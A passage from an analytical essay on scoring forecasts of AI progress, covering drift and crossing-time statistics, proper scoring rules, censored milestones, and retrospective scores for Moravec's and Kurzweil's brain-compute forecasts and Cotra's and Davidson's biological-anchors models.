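The even-odds date is nine months, while the point forecast is nearly twelve. At twelve months, the measure has an even chance of being *above* the threshold but a 64% chance of having crossed it at some point. "The expected date" could mean either date, and they are almost three months apart, so forecasters should say which one they mean.

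The true drift might also be zero or negative. With a Student t distribution for the error in the drift, the chance of this is about one in 80. With zero drift the measure would still cross eventually, but Singpurwalla points out that the average wait is infinite. With negative drift, Lee and Whitmore give the chance of ever crossing as

e^(−2d|μ| / K²)

so some of the probability belongs to "never". Medical statisticians call the share of patients who never suffer a relapse the cure rate, and a forecast of an AI milestone should likewise leave room for a threshold that AI never reaches. The random walk leaves too little room if there is a chance that progress will stop for reasons absent from the record.

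### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts should be scored with a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare their time-horizon estimates with METR's.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Zero is perfect, and lower scores are worse. For "crossed within four months", the 7-month forecast scores log 0.12, or −2.1, and the 4-month forecast scores log 0.45, or −0.8. To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q. The expected score is

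p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. This penalty is useful when overconfidence would be harmful. But the score gives no credit for near misses. If the crossing comes in March, a forecast that put all its probability on April scores no better than one that put it all on 2040.

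The continuous ranked probability score does count near misses. With F(t) as the forecast chance of having crossed by date t, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

where H(t) is 0 before the actual crossing and 1 afterwards. The score measures the gap between the forecast curve and a step at the true date, so smaller is better. For a point forecast it equals the ordinary error, which is almost eight months for the November 2026 forecast. The full distribution from the 7-month trend scores 3.4 months, because it gave some probability to early dates. The 4-month trend scores 1.1 months.

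(Both figures stop the integral after two years. If a forecast leaves any probability that the crossing will never happen, the integral over all future dates is infinite, so a scorer has to choose an end date in advance.)

A calibration check looks at many forecasts together. For each milestone, the scorer records the probability the forecast gave to a crossing by the actual crossing date. This probability was 12% for the 7-month forecast and 45% for the 4-month one. Over many milestones, the probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If they cluster near zero, the forecasts are too late, and if they cluster at both ends, the ranges are too narrow.

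Testing calibration requires more milestones than AI forecasters usually have. With ten independent milestones, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges would contain eight of the dates on average. They would contain six or fewer about one time in eight, so a sample this small can reveal only severe miscalibration.

### Milestones that have not arrived

Some milestones will not have been reached by the scoring date. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the scorer knows only that the crossing comes after that date.

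Leaving out milestones that haven't been reached makes forecasters who expect everything early look more accurate than they are. Suppose someone gives each of ten milestones a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and only four arrive by then. A scorer who counts only those four would find a perfect record, even though the forecaster was far too confident.

Both scores can include a milestone that has not been reached by the scoring date c. The logarithmic score is log(1 − F(c)), the logarithm of the forecast probability of a crossing after c. For the CRPS, the scorer integrates F(t)² up to c. The penalty is larger for forecasts that gave a higher probability to a crossing by c.

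A scorer may also know only that a crossing happened between two readings. Opus 4.6 was estimated below 16 hours in February 2026, and the next record reading, in March, was above 16 hours. If the scorer accepts both central estimates, the fairest logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecast gave to a crossing between those two dates, which was 9% for the 7-month trend and 20% for the 4-month trend. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the true crossing may have come earlier.

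The level can be censored too, because readings above 16 hours are unreliable on version 1.1. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A reading of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that AI crossed a 16-hour threshold, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 40. For such a reading, a scorer should give each forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to 16 hours or more.

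Sometimes a measure stops giving reliable readings before models reach the milestone. Lee and Whitmore describe competing risks, in which any of several events could end a patient's record and doctors observe only the first. For a 30-hour threshold on version 1.1, the competing event was that the suite ran out of hard tasks. The usual treatment, called censoring, records only that the milestone was still ahead on the last date with a reliable reading. This assumes that the record ended for reasons unrelated to progress. Here it ended because models had improved so fast, so ordinary censoring would unfairly favor slow forecasts. The best protection is to write a rule beforehand for moving the question to a new suite.

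### Forecasts that share the same years

Many forecasts on one curve can look like a large body of evidence when they really test the method only a few times. Two ten-year forecasts made one year apart share nine of their ten future shocks. Ignoring errors in the estimated drift, the correlation between their errors is

1 − s / τ

where s is the time between the two starting dates, so here it is 0.9. Twenty ten-year forecasts made in successive years cover 29 years, which is less than three separate decades.

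Recent AI forecasts have this problem. From the same November 2025 starting point, the 7-month trend predicts 16 hours a year later. Faisal reports about a working week, or 40 hours, by then, though on a new suite. That is 0.9 standard deviations above the forecast, well within its range. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. Both forecasts were too low partly because of the same few models released early in 2026, so they count as little more than one miss.

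Forecasts for different thresholds on one curve overlap in the same way. A large jump can carry AI past the 8-, 16- and 32-hour thresholds at once, so a scorer who counts three separate successes or three separate failures will overstate the evidence.

Farmer and Lafond allowed for overlap by simulation. Someone scoring AI forecasts could do the same:

1. Assume that the model is right, and use its μ and K to generate thousands of artificial records as long as the real one.
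2. Make the same overlapping forecasts on each artificial record, estimating μ and K afresh each time.
3. Score them all, and see how often a correct model scores as badly as the real forecasts did.

If simulated forecasts from a correct model often score as badly as the real ones, the real scores are no evidence against the method. With only six years of METR data before November 2025, the simulated scores would vary widely, so only a very bad real score would count against it.

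### Baselines to beat

A score of 3.4 months means little without simple rivals to compare it with.

The simplest baseline is no change, in which tomorrow's level equals today's plus a random shock. This is hard to beat for some commodities. Farmer and Lafond note that coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation, and that its history is consistent with a random walk without drift. Beating this baseline is informative only if it includes the shocks, because without them it gives any new record zero probability.

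Last year's rate, which extends only the most recent growth, is a harder baseline to beat. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The 135-day figure was available three months before the starting date of the 16-hour example and gives a point forecast of early July 2026.

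All four forecasts in the table start from 5 hours in late November 2025. The three trend forecasts take K from the straight line, and the no-change forecast uses the same K as the 7-month trend.

| Forecast | Chance of crossing within four months | Logarithmic score | CRPS over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, K = 0.92 | 3% | −3.6 | 12 months |
| 7-month doubling | 12% | −2.1 | 3.4 months |
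| Last year's rate (135 days) | 39% | −0.9 | 1.3 months |
| 4-month doubling | 45% | −0.8 | 1.1 months |

The long trend is much more accurate than assuming no change but less accurate than extrapolating last year's rate. This differs from the hindcasts on other technologies, where longer windows of data gave smaller errors. One crossing can't overturn that finding, since a short window does well whenever growth has just sped up and badly when a good year was luck. Picking the 4-month row as the best method now would also mean choosing it after seeing the result. On METR's older suite, the doubling time drops from 196 days for all models to 165 for those since 2023 and 109 for those since 2024.

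The third baseline is naive compute extrapolation. To score it in the same way, a forecaster has to turn its single requirement into a distribution. If the requirement has a median of R and an uncertainty of s factors of ten, the chance that AI has the ability by year t is

Φ((log₁₀ C(t) − log₁₀ R) / s)

where C(t) is the largest training run that developers can afford in year t. Take the earlier invented example (10^30 FLOP required, 10^26 available, fourfold yearly growth) and let s be 2. After five years the largest run is about 10^29, and the chance is 31%. But the formula also gives a 2% chance that today's largest run is already big enough. If the ability has not appeared, and the method assumes that it arrives with the compute, the forecaster has to remove that 2% and rescale the rest, which gives 29%.

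Compute extrapolation can't serve as a baseline for the 16-hour mark unless someone published a compute requirement for it beforehand. A forecaster could estimate one from the compute and time horizons of past models, but the baseline would then be another performance curve. A fair comparison needs a milestone that both methods dated in advance, such as human-level AI.

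## Scoring forecasts from the brain's computing power, 1974 to 2005

The earliest forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power are now old enough to score. The best known come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. Each forecast contains three claims: how much computing the brain does, when that much computing will be affordable, and how soon human-level ability will follow. Each claim needs its own score, because a forecaster who overestimates both the computing needed and the speed of hardware progress may still name the right year.

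In the early 1970s Moravec was writing computer vision programs for a PDP-10, a mainframe that performed about a million operations a second, and found it much too slow. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts three attempts to work out how much more power AI would need:

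| Forecast | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain, compared with circuits | 10^12 | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars, given an effort like the Apollo program |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | In a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

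Nobody can score the 1974 date, because it depended on a crash program that never happened. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. Nobody made that effort, but in 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers performed a few trillion operations a second, slightly more than the 1974 requirement.

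### How much computing the brain does

The retina is a convenient starting point because it is a part of the brain whose job engineers have copied. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
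3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

The third step is the weakest, because studying the retina can't show whether to scale by neuron count or by volume, and the choice changes the answer a hundredfold. By the counts in the same paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million), so scaling by neuron count would give 10^12. (The 1988 estimate of 10^13 must have used different counts.) Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

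Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have seemed just as plausible.

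In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil instead counts connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers this to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

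Moravec and Kurzweil both estimate that the brain has 100 trillion connections. Moravec's total of 10^14 operations a second allows one operation a second for each connection, while Kurzweil allows 200. They disagree about how much of the brain's activity an efficient program could leave out, and counting cells more carefully won't settle that.

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed methods for estimating the brain's computing power. Counting the signals that pass between neurons gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the requirement was still uncertain by a factor of 10,000 almost half a century after the first estimate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. Moravec's two retina estimates and Kurzweil's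 10^16 fall within the range from counting signals, while the 1974 estimate is a tenth of its lower end. This compares the estimates with one another, not with an outcome.

### When that much became affordable

The price of computing is much easier to check, but the answer depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number. A chip can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit precision for its price series and notes that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. 32 bits is a reasonable match for Moravec's forecasts, because he describes an instruction in *Rise of the Robots* as a basic task such as adding two 10-digit numbers, and a 10-digit number takes about 34 bits.

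Kurzweil's forecasts should get a more generous test because, for the years after 2000, they are based on the simple calculations used in neural networks. Kurzweil expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. Today's closest equivalent is 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

A graphics card for home computers, Nvidia's RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Its peak speed is 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second at 32 bits and 8.4 × 10^14 at 8 bits, according to HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives twice the 8-bit figure, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.) The table shows what each forecaster's budget, adjusted for inflation, would have bought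 at that price:

| Forecast | Target (operations per second) | Due | Bought in January 2025, 32-bit | Bought in January 2025, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | About 2030 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 | 2019 | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2023 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 |
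| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2023 | 9 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^14 |

Hardware reached Moravec's 1998 target about five years early. The price covers only the card, but if the rest of the computer doubled the cost, hardware would still reach the target before 2030 at the usual pace of improvement. The 1988 target was far too easy, and hardware probably passed it more than a decade ago.

All three of Kurzweil's forecasts were too high, by factors of 50 to 200 at 32 bits and 6 to 26 at 8 bits. Even the card's highest figure, for 4-bit numbers with half of them skipped, falls short of every target. The gap is wider for AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second. At 8 bits that is 1.75 × 10^14 operations a second for $1,000, less than half of what the gaming card offers, partly because Nvidia earns high margins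 on its data-center chips.

The size of the miss comes mainly from the price trend. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, found that the growth rate was itself growing, and fitted this formula:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2001 and 0.9 years by 2023. In Epoch AI's record of graphics processors, performance per dollar doubled only every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Since 2023, average performance per dollar for AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years, with nearly flat prices until mid-2024 and then a jump as buyers moved to a new generation.

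The slower trend also means that errors in the brain estimate shift the forecast date by more than Kurzweil claimed. He said an error of several factors of ten would shift it by only a few years. A tenfold improvement in performance per dollar takes 3.3 years if performance per dollar doubles every year, but 8.2 years at the pace of graphics processors. At that pace, Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers 33 years of hardware progress instead of 13.

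Moravec's success does not extend to memory. The 1998 paper estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each connection, and forecast that cheap machines would match both the brain's speed and its memory in the 2020s. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of that estimate.

### An error band for the 2030 forecast

Moravec published no error range for the $1,000 machine, but the formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on other technologies can supply one. This is a reconstruction, using mostly figures that Moravec had at the time:

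1. *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new $1,600 laptop that ran 500 million instructions a second, or 3.1 × 10^8 for each $1,000. Reaching 10^14 from there takes a 320,000-fold improvement, whose natural logarithm is 12.7.
2. Moravec reports a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, a doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and a doubling every year by the late 1990s. Counting the whole of the 1990s at the yearly rate, that makes about 36 doublings in 59 years, a drift of 0.42 a year.
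3. Dividing 12.7 by 0.42 gives 30 years from late 1999, so the point forecast is early 2030, the same as Moravec's.
4. The straight line that relates drift to volatility gives a K of 0.34. With a lead time of 30 years, 59 yearly changes and correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the error is 3.1 in the logarithm. Dividing by the drift turns this into 7.4 years.

The forecast is therefore 2030, give or take seven years. The hardware arrived in January 2025, about 0.7 standard deviations early, which is within that range. Using the lower volatility of 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors narrows the range to about five years either way, and the arrival date still falls within it.

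Under the same long trend, Kurzweil's forecast of 2 × 10^16 by 2023 would have had roughly one chance in a thousand of coming true. He erred by trusting the latest acceleration more than the long record. The long trend was the better fit for a quarter-century of computer prices, though not for METR's 16-hour mark.

Two things make this test easier than a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond published their line in 2015, using some data from after 1999. The series also starts with a laptop's speed on ordinary instructions and ends with a graphics processor's peak speed, which is only useful for work that can be split into thousands of parallel pieces. Neural networks can be split this way, but Moravec had no particular reason to expect that video game chips would supply the computing power.

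### Whether ability followed

Moravec expected ability to arrive later than the hardware. The 1998 paper compares human skills to a landscape that rising water slowly covers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. *Rise of the Robots* similarly predicts that robots will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after the hardware becomes cheap.

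Kurzweil allowed about six years. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2005 book predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil meant that the computer's intelligence would be indistinguishable from a person's. A list of predictions in Computerwoche adds one that has failed, that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025.

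The score for 2029 depends on what counts:

| Definition of the milestone | Status in December 2026 | Kurzweil's 2029 | Moravec's 2048–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in a short text conversation | Reached by 2025 | Too late by four years | Too late by more than 20 |
| Doing office work to the standard expected of an employee | Not reached in Hong's test at Epoch AI | Still open | Still open |
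| Matching people in every skill, including physical ones | Not reached | Still open | Still open |

For the short conversation, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This test is much easier than the one Kurzweil had in mind, because an expert with several hours would probably find weaknesses that a stranger misses in five minutes. Under either of the stricter definitions, AI has not yet reached the capability, so the forecasts are censored and a fair scorer can only note that they gave little probability to an arrival before now.

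Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's argument will not have been right. He called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, as scanners improved exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never measured the speed of this research in years or compared it with the speed of hardware progress, so he did not show that the software would be ready in time. Developers instead built today's leading models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed map of the brain.

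They also did so on far more hardware than $1,000 buys. A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 160,000 years to perform the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. Both forecasters estimated the computing needed to run a brain and left out most of what an AI needs to learn. Moravec came closer to accounting for training. He suggested that "big computers at the factory" with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would do the training and copy the results into many robots. A computer of that size would still need about 160 years to train Grok 4. Cotra's 2020 report centered its forecast on training compute.

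In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well, and the paper's best example of it is Moore's law. Forecasts of the "Moore's law hence AI" type treat AI as grind. That is valid only if AI needs no new insight, which the forecasters often assume without argument.

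Still, Moravec was right that AI needed faster computers, which many experts denied. McCarthy's view that 1970s computers were fast enough now looks wrong, because a PDP-10 would have needed 16 trillion years to train Grok 4. Moravec also pointed out that AI researchers were stuck at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, as budgets shrank about as fast as prices fell, and that programs for reading, speech recognition and driving improved soon after researchers got faster computers. That record supports the claim that ability depends on hardware, but it doesn't show how much hardware human-level ability requires.

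### The wider record of dated predictions

Two forecasters are a very small sample, so Armstrong and Sotala looked at many more. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint wherever the predictor gave a range. The main findings were:

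- Experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more.
- Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39%).
- The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern of lead times.
- Predictors did not tend to put AI at the end of their own lives, as a popular theory held. Only 12 of the 55 whose life expectancy Armstrong could estimate came within five years of it.

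This is good evidence that expertise added little, since most of the forecasters can't be right when they disagree so much. Armstrong and Sotala attribute this to a lack of feedback, because an expert who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out how wrong the prediction was.

The database can't show how accurate the predictions were. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had necessarily failed, and the other 80 had no outcome yet. A lead time of 16 to 25 years isn't wrong just because people in the 1960s also chose it. A forecaster who said "20 years" in 2010 meant 2030, which is still in the future. The predictions also weren't independent. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of a collection of such forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group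 of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions have outcomes. Armstrong split the forecasts for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 105 statements and asked volunteers to judge each one as of that year. Thirty-four of them returned 3,078 judgments:

| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
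| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

In an earlier round of scoring, about as many of the same book's predictions for 2009 were right as wrong. The results were therefore much worse with a lead time of 20 years than with ten.

The 24% success rate covers statements on everything from schools to encryption, so it doesn't measure how well Kurzweil forecast AI in particular. The five statements that the volunteers unanimously called false all concern virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. Some statements were only early, such as the one about relationships with automated companions, which few people had in 2019 but many have now. Vague wording also affects the result. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the scoring, points out that a judge who misreads a prediction will usually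 mark it false, because most random statements about the future are false. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the failures were more common than he expected.

### Do we remember only the lucky ones?

Moravec and Kurzweil may be famous today partly because their dates now look reasonable. If enough people name dates spread over a century, some will be close to any outcome, and later writers will quote those people. One follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), examines five cases openly chosen for their fame, including Kurzweil's 1999 book.

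Less celebrated forecasting records suggest the objection is serious. In 1962 I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Luu scored several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%.

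The cleanest comparison is with a group chosen before the outcome was known. Muehlhauser reports that a 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By any strict definition of human-level AI, the first two groups, about six in ten of the experts, expected it too early. Moravec's date of about 2050 matches the forecast of the 42% who said more than 50 years.

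Selection by fame affects the hardware forecasts less than the forecasts of human-level ability. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted how many operations a given price would buy by a given date, and Moravec derived his predictions from a published price record that anyone could have extended in 1998. Kurzweil is at least as famous as Moravec and missed by a factor of about 100, so fame did not depend on getting the hardware right. But the two used similar records of computer prices, and one success and one failure can't establish how often such forecasts work. The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's tests are much better evidence that price trends can be extended with a known error. No comparable set of tests exists for the step from affordable hardware to human-level ability, where fame could most easily be mistaken for skill.

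## Scoring the biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its successor

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to *train* an AI of similar ability. Most readers know the report as "biological anchors". It forecast a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

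AI has not yet had the transformative impact that the forecast predicts, so nobody can score the predicted date. But the forecast depends on spending on training runs, the price of computing and the progress of algorithms, all of which researchers have since measured.

### Six guesses at the requirement

The model starts from the compute that a developer would need to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra made six guesses, each anchored to a biological quantity. Three of them share a chain of reasoning, which Rohin Shah summarized in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*:

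1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second.
2. Engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so an AI would need about 10^16.
3. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
4. Scaling laws from earlier models suggest that it would need about 10^13 training examples.
5. Each example lasts H seconds, so the total is roughly H × 10^30 FLOP. (The medians multiply to a tenth of that, but Cotra combined whole distributions.)

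H is the effective horizon, the length of experience a model needs before it learns whether it did well. In the examples from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a slot machine shows the result in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). METR's time horizon is a different quantity that measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes.

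The other three anchors are the computing a brain does while growing up, the computing that all animals' nervous systems did during evolution, and the size of the human genome. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by about 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP a second for each, roughly the figure for a nematode worm. The product is 10^41. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022):

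| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
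| Evolution | Training has to repeat evolution's search | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that none of these is enough. (*Grokking bioanchors* swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, but Shah and Astral Codex Ten both give them as shown.) The lifetime figure was originally much lower, at about 10^24. Cotra raised it partly because the original figure implied that developers should already have built transformative AI.

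### From a requirement to a date

For each year, the model compares the requirement with the largest training run that someone could and would pay for:

requirement with 2020 algorithms / gain from better algorithms ≤ dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, until the total gain reached a cap between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

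Nearly all the model's uncertainty is in the compute requirement, because the model uses a single number for the compute available in a given year. The model gave transformative AI a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest.

### What Davidson added

Cotra's model treats progress as an outside input. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson let AI speed up its own development. He kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, with a median of 10^36 FLOP in his version, and assumed that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP. Between those two points, AI takes over a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

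If AI automates a share s of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − s). Because AI can also do far more of the tasks it automates, Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is the cube of that factor. Automating half of research would therefore make it two to eight times faster. With his best-guess settings, AI takes about 5 years to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, compared with about 12 if it gives no help.

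Davidson also replaced Cotra's fixed trend in computing prices with something very close to an experience curve, using cumulative research spending in place of cumulative production. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brought roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brought 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Nordhaus's objection to learning exponents applies here too, since research spending grew alongside many other causes of progress.

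Davidson's median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's model. He attributed about six of those years to AI's help and about two to faster growth in spending. Like Cotra, he assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. He called his assumption conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years.

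### How the inputs compare with the record

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate up to 2025. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so under her assumptions it would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025, and $1 billion would buy a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, used 5 × 10^26. The forecast was about 20% below that estimate, even though the largest runs had grown several thousandfold since 2020.

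Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reaches a similar verdict. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with trends measured by Epoch AI. Spending and hardware prices came close in both models. Algorithmic progress did not:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
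| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.3× to 1.5× a year, depending on the chips |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× a year | 3× a year |

According to the review, both models also left out the growing length of training runs. The omission matters less for Cotra's model, because spending on a run already reflects its length.

The good score for spending may not last. Cotra expected spending on a training run to grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth in total compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Both rates are far above the forecast, but they include spending on chips that serve customers, so they don't show how fast spending on the largest training run is growing.

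The two accounts disagree about how fast the original models expected effective compute to grow. Crox gives about 2.5-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 settle the matter:

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (FLOP per dollar) × 1.32 (algorithms) = 2.5

Davidson's default settings give nearly the same total before AI begins to help. The higher figure is probably a mistake, since the review also gives 3.6-fold for the measured growth of physical compute. Multiplying that by 3 for algorithms gives the review's measured total of 10.7-fold. Crox gets about 12-fold because he used a higher estimate for physical compute.

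Neither original total describes 2020 to 2025, the years that have been easiest to score. Cotra estimated that the most expensive run in 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million. To reach $1 billion in five years, spending alone had to grow 2.6-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

### Dates with corrected inputs

Davidson's model predicted full automation around 2040 with its default settings, and predicts it around 2030 with updated inputs. Epoch AI's measured growth rates explain only about half of that change, since they alone move the date to late 2034. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers.

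The rest came from a new estimate of the compute required. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the estimate for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The new estimate may well be better, but it is a judgment made two years later about the one input nobody had measured. It doesn't show that the original model would have been right with better data on algorithms.

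A simpler calculation separates the two effects by leaving Cotra's requirements alone. Under her assumptions, effective compute in mid-2025 would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, counting a fourfold gain from algorithms since 2020. With threefold growth a year the gain is 243-fold, and Grok 4's run becomes 1.2 × 10^29. The table extends each figure at its own rate, 2.5-fold or 10.7-fold a year, until it reaches each anchor's median:

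| Anchor | Date with original inputs | Date with measured inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Passed in 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
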